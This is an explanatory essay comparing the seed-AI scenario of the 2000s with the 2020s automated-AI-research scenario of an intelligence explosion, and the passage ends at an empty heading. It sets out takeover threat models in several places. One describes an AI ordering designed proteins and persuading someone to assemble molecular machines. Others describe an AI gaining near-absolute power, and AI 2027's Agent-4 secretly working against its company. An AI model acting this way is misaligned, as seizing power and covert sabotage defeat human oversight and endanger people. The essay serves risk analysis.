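# Seed AI and automated AI research: two scenarios of an intelligence explosion compared

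## What an intelligence explosion is, and the two scenarios in outline

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which more capable machines design still more capable machines, at an increasing pace. Nobody has observed one, but people have argued about the idea for more than sixty years, and it has taken two main forms. Around 2000, a small group of writers expected a single project to build a "seed AI", a program that would rewrite its own code until it was far more intelligent than any human. In the 2020s, many researchers, and some of the companies that build AI, began to describe a different route, in which a company's AI models take over its AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Both scenarios start from the same short argument.

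### Good's argument

The argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The version that everyone quotes is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. The rest goes as follows:

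1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
3. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, then a machine better than anything humans can design is also better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. It can therefore design its own superior.
4. That superior is a better designer again, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to whatever it designs.

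Good left the last two steps largely to the reader; the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled them out.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, but later writers, including Chalmers, often end the quotation just before it, which makes Good sound more optimistic than he was. In the 1959 lecture he had already named the extermination of the human race as one possible outcome.

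Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was better than every human at designing AI systems would be enough to start the sequence, even if it was bad at law and poetry. This matters for the newer scenario, which requires only models that can do AI research.

Good's argument is also weaker than it seems, because it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the series never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gives the more everyday example of a program that makes other programs run faster, applied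 to its own source code. He guesses at a gain of perhaps 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. An explosion therefore needs a further premise. Chalmers uses the "proportionality thesis", which Yampolskiy summarises as the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Much of the modern debate is about the empirical question of whether anything like this holds for real AI research.

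Chalmers put the argument more cautiously than most of its supporters. He distinguished AI of at least average human level, AI above the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that the first will come within centuries and that each of the others will follow within decades of the one before, unless what he called "defeaters" (disasters, disinclination or active prevention) stop people or machines from using their abilities. He kept the dates loose deliberately. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI", had predicted in 1996 that the explosion would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers also assumed that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, though he granted that a critic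 might deny this.

### The vocabulary

Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. The strict sense of the term excludes human involvement, while the loose sense allows it. Yampolskiy made much the same distinction between "direct" recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications, and "indirect" forms, such as a human scientist and an AI program working as a team. He also required that the system become better at improving itself. By this standard, a program that buys itself more memory of the same type does not qualify, because it runs faster but is no better at self-improvement. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

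Some of the apparent disagreement in 2026 over whether recursive self-improvement had begun comes from using the term in both a strict and a loose sense. In May, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) used the loose sense when it suggested that recursive self-improvement "may already be underway", since new coding models can debug themselves, though it added that humans were still in the loop. In June Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote of recursive self-improvement "We are not there yet", in a statement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The same statement said that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average. That figure measures volume and is by itself weak evidence of how fast the models improve, but it does mean that AI was already helping to build AI, so Anthropic's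 denial makes sense only in the strict sense.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A hard takeoff, also known as "foom", lasts minutes to months, which is too short for the rest of the world to respond. Older texts define the term more narrowly. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) limits a hard takeoff to days or hours and calls one that takes "months or years" slow, so a takeoff of six months would be hard only under the broader definition.

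Some of the most dramatic forecasts combined Good's idea with a second one, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He also insists that speed and intelligence are separate, since a machine could think faster without thinking better. In a footnote he mentions a variant from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, a "population explosion" in which the number of artificial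 AI researchers grows rapidly. This variant is close to what people now expect.

The newer scenario also uses some terms from machine learning. A glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center describes machine learning as the part of AI in which models learn patterns from data, without programmers writing fixed rules for them. Models learn through training, in which computers run enormous quantities of text or other data through a network and at each step slightly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs improve. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are a file, so the company can copy them and run thousands of copies at once, and a thief could steal them. An engineer who reads the file learns very little about how the model works, unlike someone reading well-written source code. Compute is the processing power used to train models, run them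 and carry out experiments.

### The two scenarios

In the scenario of about 2000 to 2008, programmers write a seed AI, which Yudkowsky (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky wrote that the cycle might end when the AI reaches the limits of its hardware, or when it becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology (machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules) and with it whatever further hardware it needs. By 2001, he expected by default one such AI, an extremely rapid takeoff, and "nearly absolute physical power" for the AI at the end, at least potentially. Human input might stop mattering early on, so the programmers would have to get the AI's goals right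 the first time.

In the scenario of the 2020s, a large company that already trains leading AI models uses many copies of its best model as researchers and engineers. They write code, run experiments, prepare data and look for better training methods. The company uses their findings to train a better model, which takes over the work and does it faster. At first people direct the research and check the results, but they do less of this as the models improve. The company may use each new model internally for some time before the public sees it. If better algorithms, data and training methods are enough to keep progress accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The research organisation Forethought expects the most sudden takeoff in this case, of those it considers, but its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates that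 training a new leading model takes about three months. At that rate, one full cycle takes longer than an entire hard takeoff as Yudkowsky defined it in 2001, although smaller improvements to an existing model come faster and the training time might itself shrink.

### From 2000 to 2026

The seed AI scenario is associated mainly with Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, treated seed AI as the method for creating smarter-than-human intelligence. *Creating Friendly AI* followed in 2001. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave a theory of the mind that such a project would have to build. It divides general intelligence into five levels, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts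 and deliberation. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's purpose in terms of Good's argument, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length on a blog about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. The institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). By then the definition of an intelligence explosion had begun to loosen. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both at the institute, described it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. This definition does not require a program that edits itself. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much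 wider public, along with his term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

Meanwhile, AI developed along other lines. In 2015 Yampolskiy still called recursive self-improvement "a purely theoretical concept", with no known working example. The advances of the 2010s came from training neural networks, and those of the 2020s came from training very large ones on much of the text of the internet. Good had guessed at this direction in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and left it to later machines to find other principles.

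Once large models could write useful code, the idea of AI improving AI no longer depended on a specially built program. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups worked out scenarios in which the models do the research, including *AI 2027*, a dated narrative of how events might go, and the Forethought reports. Semafor cites a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, in which 23 thought an intelligence explosion could follow if AI systems took over AI research, and 20 saw a "severe and urgent" risk in such automation. The sample is tiny, and saying that an explosion could happen is a weak claim, but the idea had clearly spread beyond mailing lists. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* included a forecast that within a year or two the effective "workforce" of each leading American AI company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then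 hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. This forecast puts a date on the population explosion Solomonoff described. By June, Anthropic was publishing internal figures on how much its models had sped up its work.

People can accept Good's argument and still disagree about all five points in the table below.

| Assumption | Seed AI, about 2000–2008 | Automated AI research, 2020s |
|---|---|---|
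| What improves | A program rewrites its own code and architecture | Models do the research behind their successors |
| Speed | Human level to superintelligence in hours, days or weeks | Months to years; disputed |
| Size of project | One project, possibly a small team | A large company with data centres |
| Secrecy | Little or no warning outside the project | Internal use ahead of release |
| Advantage | Nearly absolute physical power for the first AI to take off | A lead for whoever owns the chips and algorithms; its size disputed |

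## The seed AI scenario of the 2000s

Yudkowsky never set out the whole seed AI scenario in one place, so a reader has to assemble it from four texts. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) gave a theory of how to build the program. *Creating Friendly AI*, from the same year, used that theory as background and covered how to make the program "Friendly", meaning that it would benefit people and not harm them. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) developed the theory of the mind further. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, presented the case to a wider readership. The older *Plan to Singularity* shows what he believed before he decided that a small team would be enough.

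### From a crude mind to physical power

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky expected a successful project to begin with a simplified version of the whole system, a "complete but imbecilic mind", and to add complexity from there. Human designers can do this because they can plan many parts together. Evolution has no foresight and keeps a new feature only if it is useful immediately, so it produced very complex animal minds first and general intelligence late. The important claim is that any intelligence at all, however primitive, "becomes a tool" for constructing more. Yudkowsky thought even a primitive mind would need a tremendous amount of working machinery, and he advised AI researchers to assume that the problem is always harder than it looks, "even after you take this rule into account".

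The programmers then improve the program with its own help. The most concrete account of this stage is in *The Plan to Singularity*, where Yudkowsky called source code the natural domain of AI. Humans have a visual cortex but no equivalent for code, so he compared the human programmer to a "blind painter" who draws a picture pixel by pixel. The AI would begin as an intelligent debugger and later become part of the programming language. The timeline later includes a self-optimizing compiler (a compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run). Yudkowsky expected companies to pay for the early versions because they would make software cheaper to develop. In this respect, the plan of 2000 was closer to the AI industry of the 2020s than anything he wrote in the next few years.

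Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which modified its own rules of thumb. He credited it with results in game-playing and circuit design that no human had produced. By 2002 he granted that Lenat's results were controversial and "may have been mildly exaggerated". He was surprised that almost no later AI system had reused Eurisko's design, and guessed that this was because the design was complicated and the source code was not open.

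At some point the program's own changes start to matter more than the programmers' changes. Yudkowsky called this the "takeoff point" but didn't settle where it lies. *Creating Friendly AI* says that self-improvement might take off only near human-level intelligence, or that a self-modifying system without general intelligence could already begin an open-ended build-up. In a February 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI developer Ben Goertzel treated the self-modification that a human brain manages as a separate kind, because the brain's basic methods of learning and storing knowledge never change. A program that can change those methods as well has much more room to improve, but also more ways to damage itself. LessWrong's *seed ai*, a later wiki definition, describes an AI that goes from minimal intelligence to human level or beyond "without human intervention". This simplifies the early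 texts, in which people do a good deal of the work before the takeoff point.

After the takeoff point, capability rises steeply. In what Yudkowsky called the "default" case, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then reaches the limits of technology, including nanotechnology, as fast as the physical world allows. Physical constraints could have slowed this progress considerably, because an AI that thinks quickly but depends on human factories has to wait for them.

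Yudkowsky (2006) describes a way around this. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to design ones that do particular jobs. It sends the designs to commercial laboratories that make such molecules to order, and persuades or pays somebody to mix what arrives. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process might take a week from the time the AI could solve the folding problem. He added that this route was "strictly something I am thinking of" and that the AI might find a better one. The route was an illustration, but the scenario needs some fast way for the AI to act on the world. Otherwise the AI would still depend on people after an intelligence explosion inside a computer.

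In these texts, a successful project would also produce an AI with great power. *Creating Friendly AI* quotes a passage from *General Intelligence and Seed AI* that describes the project's purpose as creating a "Transition Guide", an AI that could develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through whatever came next. The most extreme version was the "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space, so that nobody can kill or alter another person without permission. Yudkowsky treated this as a side issue that made the stakes clear. He argued that an AI could have such power without dominating anyone, because the taste for dominating others is a product of human evolution.

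### The advantages of a machine mind

Why should a program get through these steps so much faster than people have? *Levels of Organization* has a closing part on the advantages that other kinds of mind could have over evolved ones, especially for self-improvement. Across the texts, the main claims are these:

- A program can examine and change its own design. People have very little access of this kind. As Yudkowsky put it, you can remember a birthday party, but you can't remember your hippocampus encoding the memory.
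- It could have a sense for code, as people have a sense for shapes and colours.
- It can think faster. Yudkowsky gave 200 cycles per second as the speed of human neurons, and computer chips were already running at more than a billion. The 2006 chapter supposes a millionfold speed-up, at which a year of thought takes about half a minute.
- It can use more hardware. A person can't add a second brain.
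- It can make copies of itself, each with everything that the original has learned.

The argument depends mostly on the AI's access to its own design. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person but couldn't change how it thinks would get through an enormous amount of work, which could be dangerous enough, but it would become a better designer of minds only through what it learned along the way. Extra hardware is similarly limited, because the AI would have only what people supply until it could earn, steal or manufacture more. An AI that can improve its own design can use its design ability to increase that same ability, which is what Good's argument requires. Its sense for code would strengthen this feedback, and its speed would shorten each round.

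Copying is the least important factor in this scenario, which by default has only one AI and no step that requires a second. Copying is central to the 2020s scenario, where the copies are the research workforce.

Access to its own internals helps a program only if it understands them. Yudkowsky imagined a program that people had designed part by part, in source code written for people to read. *Levels of Organization* lists neural networks among the "standalone" tools of AI, useful in the early stages of a project but no substitute for a designed system. If the first capable AI were mostly a neural network, it could have complete access to its own file and still not know what to change.

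### The chain reaction

None of these advantages shows that self-improvement will keep going. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with the first nuclear reactor, a large pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006.

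Yudkowsky asked readers to think of self-improvements in the same way, with each one making others possible. He argued that there is a huge difference between an average of 0.9994 further improvements and an average of 1.0006. The arithmetic bears him out, provided there are enough rounds. Suppose that a project begins with 1,000 improvements. After n rounds, the number of new improvements in each round is

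1,000 × kⁿ

After 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 400,000 with k = 1.0006 and two or three with k = 0.9994. The process eventually stops in the second case but not in the first. The total in the second case is still large, because each initial improvement leads to about 1/(1 − k), or 1,667, improvements, including itself.

Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The first was that steady progress in AI might have an abrupt result, so a long period without runaway improvement would not show that none was coming. The physicists had added material to the pile steadily, each layer much like the last, and the dramatic change came when k passed 1. The second lesson was that the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of what it produces. Fermi's team needed years of physics to build a working pile, but the reaction inside it then ran on the timescale of neutrons.

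The details of the pile also support an argument for a slower takeoff. Its neutron intensity doubled about every two minutes, which was slow enough for people to control. The growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came out several seconds late, and k was above 1 only with those included. Yudkowsky calculated that if the prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI development could have a similar delay. Some improvements need only a change to the code, while others need a long experiment, a new chip or a new training run. If the quick improvements alone can't keep k above 1, the slow ones will limit the speed of the whole process.

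That wait can be very long. At k = 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. If a round lasts a tenth of a second, as it did on average in the pile, doubling takes about two minutes. If a round lasts three months, which is Forethought's estimate for training a new leading model, doubling takes almost 290 years. So a k just above 1 is enough for an explosion only if the rounds are extremely short, and with slow rounds k has to be much higher. The hard takeoff therefore needs two of the advantages above: the AI's access to its own design, which gives it a chance of getting k above 1, and its speed, which makes the rounds short.

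The analogy doesn't provide a value for k. Fermi could measure the pile as it grew and calculate when it would go critical, but nobody had a comparable measurement for self-improving programs in 2006. A nuclear pile also holds far more uranium than a short run uses up, so k stays roughly steady unless somebody moves the control rods. A program may find its easiest improvements first, as in Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds up its own code. In that case k falls as the program improves, and can drop from above 1 to below 1. Yudkowsky made his main argument that returns would stay high in the 2008 debate with Hanson.

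### Forecast or precaution

Some of the most striking statements in *Creating Friendly AI* are cautious design assumptions rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky explained the difference with a toll bridge. To be cautious, someone estimating its revenue should assume that half as many people will use it as expected, while the engineer should assume ten times as many as expected, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He thought that AI designers should reason like the engineer, and he set out both kinds of assumption side by side. The table below gives the main ones.

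| Matter | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and needs people or real-world experience | Rapid and self-directed |
| Takeoff point | Near human-level intelligence | Possible without general intelligence |
| Length of takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Power | The AI has to cooperate with people to succeed | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology |
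| Mistakes | Somebody can always pull the plug | No unrecoverable mistakes |

Yudkowsky supported the designer's column with an argument about the stakes. A badly designed AI that controls traffic endangers a few million drivers, while one with nanotechnology endangers billions of people. By a simple calculation, a 0.1 per cent chance of the AI with nanotechnology deserves as much attention as the certainty of the one that controls traffic. Someone could accept this argument and still think a hard takeoff very unlikely.

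Yudkowsky treated the hard takeoff as both a precaution and a prediction. He wrote that he pictured an extremely rapid takeoff partly because it was the cautious assumption, but also because it was "actually the most likely scenario". He treated the AI's nanotechnology the same way, including it in both the designer's column of the table and the default scenario. It would still be unfair to quote the table as evidence of what he predicted.

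Yudkowsky did not, however, consider the assumption of a single AI cautious for a designer. The cautious assumption was a world of many different AIs, in which one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. He expected a single AI anyway, because he thought the first to improve itself would do so too quickly for others to matter. This was purely a forecast, and most of the reason for it disappears if the takeoff is slow.

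Yudkowsky changed his mind about the size of the project within about a year. *The Plan to Singularity* originally held that "a true mind is simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding, and proposed spreading the work across volunteers and a new industry. After the Singularity Institute began in July 2000, he added a note that replaced this plan with a seed AI built by a private research team. He kept the older plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

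The hardware shrank as well. In *The next 100 months*, an imagined timeline posted to a mailing list in late 1999, people all over the world donate their spare computing power on the eighth of each month, and the seed AI starts running on one of those days. *The Plan to Singularity* preferred rented supercomputers, because a program spread over the internet would be an easy target for regulation or protest. In January 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked him where the project plan and the funding and staffing plan were.

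The question was reasonable, because the note in *The Plan to Singularity* attributes the change largely to a better theoretical understanding of seed AI and does not mention results from a working program. This assumption had the least support of any in the scenario, yet Yudkowsky kept to it for years. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) quotes a recruitment text from about 2005 in which Yudkowsky wrote that his latest theory might allow the project to manage with fewer people, though they would "have to be brilliant".

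### The dates

Some of the early dates were targets rather than forecasts. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the date for completing the project and said that 2005 would be better. Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date". He had chosen it as the probable deadline for overtaking other, more destructive technologies. The one that worried him was nanotechnology, which he guessed in 1999 would arrive no later than 2010 and thought people would almost certainly misuse. That same year, he estimated that the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass human intelligence was 2020.

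By 2001, the Singularity Institute's best guess was that its "final-stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The most likely date was now about ten years earlier, and it coincided with the date by which Yudkowsky had wanted the work finished. Over the same period, he had decided that a small team could do the job. Either a better theory or wishful thinking could explain both changes, and the coincidence with his target date makes wishful thinking hard to rule out.

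Garfinkel rightly counts the guess of 2005 to 2020 as a clear failure, since the institute never built the AI and no transhuman AI existed by the end of 2020. But his quotation leaves out the next sentence, in which the institute called the timescale only a guess that depended heavily on funding. His post also describes Flare, a programming language that the institute commissioned for writing seed AI. Its promoters expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Flare is better evidence of overconfidence than the date, because the claims about it came with no such warning.

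The institute soon became vaguer about timing. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post, reproduces what appears to be the institute's own description of its subject, which places smarter-than-human intelligence in "the next few years or decades". The description also includes other possible routes, such as enhancing the human brain or linking brains directly to computers. Much later, Yudkowsky called naming particular years a harmful habit of thought.

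### What Yudkowsky disowned

On his personal website, Yudkowsky asks readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. This includes *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, *Creating Friendly AI* and the guess of 2005 to 2020. *Levels of Organization*, from 2002, falls just outside the disavowal, although Garfinkel describes it as covering everything before 2003. Neither cutoff covers the 2006 chapter, so the chain-reaction argument still counts as one he meant to defend.

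People disagree about how much the early failures should count against Yudkowsky. His defenders point out that he was barely 20 in 1999, and that hardly anyone in his circle was putting probabilities on forecasts at the time. Garfinkel concedes that he deliberately chose bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. But he notes that when Yudkowsky has written about his early mistakes, he mainly discusses underestimating how difficult and important it would be to make the AI safe. That is a different mistake from expecting a few people to build it within ten years.

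Part of the scenario rests on the same idea as Yudkowsky's failed dates. He expected the AI soon, and from a small team, because he thought that a good enough theory of the mind would make the job small. He gave up the dates, but in the published debate with Hanson he still tended to picture a programming team much like those that already existed, which would find some deep new insights and work on them in private until its AI could reprogram itself. He borrowed someone else's phrase for this, "a brain in a box in a basement".

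## The automated-research scenario of the 2020s

The newer scenario doesn't need a theory of the mind, because it starts from companies that already train capable models without one. The people who have described it in detail mostly agree on the order of events but disagree about how fast each step would come and whether the process would stall partway.

### From writing code to choosing directions

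Research at a leading AI company falls roughly into two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, and build the datasets and practice environments that models train on. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, decide which ideas deserve computing time, and interpret the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) arranges these tasks on a ladder, with software engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, proposing them, and setting the direction of research programmes. Higher tasks generally take longer, need more experience, and look harder to automate.

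Models have started with coding, the lowest level of research work. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) attributes this to the large amount of existing code to learn from and to the fact that it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. In most versions of the scenario, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, known in the field as "research taste", is among the last things that humans contribute.

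Models also speed up the development of their successors by producing training material. Companies use them to filter data and grade answers at a scale that human graders couldn't match. Models can also build environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score. An employee of one leading company told Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments, far more than he could have built himself.

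### Full automation and the number of copies

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines the end of this process as ASARA, or "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". These systems can do every task in AI research and development, and could replace any remote worker at the leading AI companies. The definition excludes physical work, such as installing chips in a data centre. It also covers only what the systems can do, so a company could have ASARA and still choose to employ people.

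The scenario depends mostly on the number of copies, so each copy only has to match a human researcher. Training a model takes far more processing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that a company able to train a leading model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years, as models grew. If each copy were as good as a top human researcher, the company would have the equivalent of millions of such researchers.

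The copies might work slowly at first. Some models do much better when they spend longer on a problem, and the first systems to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of processing for each second of human thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expected the required processing time to fall soon afterwards as the software improved.

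They estimated that software efficiency in early 2025 was doubling about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training models and about four months for running them. They guessed that an automated workforce might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

### Faster progress on the same chips

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, not just a one-time jump in speed. Eth and Davidson used a toy model to show what would make this happen. In the model, one AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month on how to run the AI with less processing power. After two papers, the AI needs half as much, so the same chips can run two researchers.

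Improvements also get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The two researchers need six papers, which takes them three months, and the four researchers who follow need 18, which takes four and a half. The workforce is still growing, but each doubling is slower than the last. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle". If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, so in theory efficiency would become infinite by then, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers described. Physical limits would stop the growth at some point, but Eth and Davidson saw no good reason to expect those limits to be only slightly above the level of the first ASARA systems.

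The result depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of 2. Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson expressed this as r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress on fixed hardware accelerates. Their best guess for r is about 0.5 to 2, so progress may or may not accelerate.

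A fizzle could still bring dramatic progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about thirty times better in ten months. Eth and Davidson thought this might be similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI from better software and more hardware combined. This improvement, however, would start from systems that can already do all AI research.

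Eth and Davidson concluded that the time needed to retrain models would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The doublings couldn't keep getting shorter if every new generation needed a training run of several months, but they argued that better algorithms also make training more efficient. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish a two-month run in about three weeks and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable. Eth and Davidson were less sure about experiments, which also need chips, and they called both problems open questions.

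### Explosions that need more hardware

An explosion could also involve hardware. Forethought distinguishes the software version from an "AI-technology" explosion, in which AI also takes over chip design at companies such as Nvidia, and a "full-stack" explosion, in which robots build and run the chip factories. The table gives Forethought's estimates. Effective compute means processing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

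| Type | What AI automates | Longest delay | Rough odds that progress accelerates | Growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (months) | 50% | About 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Refitting factories and making new chips (many months) | 75% | About 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip design and all the physical work of making chips | Building new factories (years) | 90% | About 10²³ times, using energy captured on Earth |

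The odds improve further down the table because each type adds a feedback loop to those above it. The loop in physical production is particularly reliable, since doubling the number of robots can double the rate at which they build more, even if the technology never improves. But the delays also get longer down the table, so the explosions with better odds would start more slowly. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that the software and chip-design loops prove too weak, and that a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and only later becomes extremely fast. The odds are very rough and don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

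Software research would probably be automated first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. Much of chip designers' knowledge is harder to turn into training data, because they are employed by other companies and often learn by working under more experienced colleagues. Yudkowsky's seed AI could skip the factories because it had molecular machines. The modern scenario starts with ordinary factories, so it matters much more whether software improvements alone are enough for an intelligence explosion.

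### The story of OpenBrain

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, presents the software version as a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland were among its main authors. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

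The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain makes its models good at AI research to outpace them. The story measures the effect with a pace multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes progress that comes from using more chips.

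| Date in the story | System | Ability | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes quickly, but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | Improved version of the same model | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best research engineers; has the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
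| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the research; most human staff can no longer contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's best system | Matches the best human researchers, at far higher speed | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously, updating its weights every day with data that the previous day's version generated. Thousands of copies then help find the methods behind Agent-3, including one called iterated distillation and amplification. The amplification step uses much more processing power than usual on a problem, for example by letting the model work longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. The distillation step trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, using less processing power. The company can then amplify the new model and repeat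 the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned in a similar way, but a game of Go has a clear winner. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models can also judge work with no clear right answer, such as research.

By March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. The pace multiplier is only 4, because experiments take time and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. In June the company uses 6 per cent of its processing power to run 250,000 copies and 25 per cent to run experiments. Research would slow by half if the remaining humans left. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed, and a shortage of chips for experiments limits the multiplier to about 50.

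The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of normal AI progress. More chips provide the other half, and at first the supply of chips grows no faster than before, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole only about five times faster. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses this calculation to answer the objection that a shortage of chips would keep progress gradual. It argues that the shortage slows progress, but better researchers also get more out of the chips they have. The multiplier also doesn't measure how much is left to discover. If ordinary research would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would run out after 18 to 37 days.

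OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public, and China steals a copy. In the autumn, safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, depending on the response to these signs.

### Where the multipliers come from

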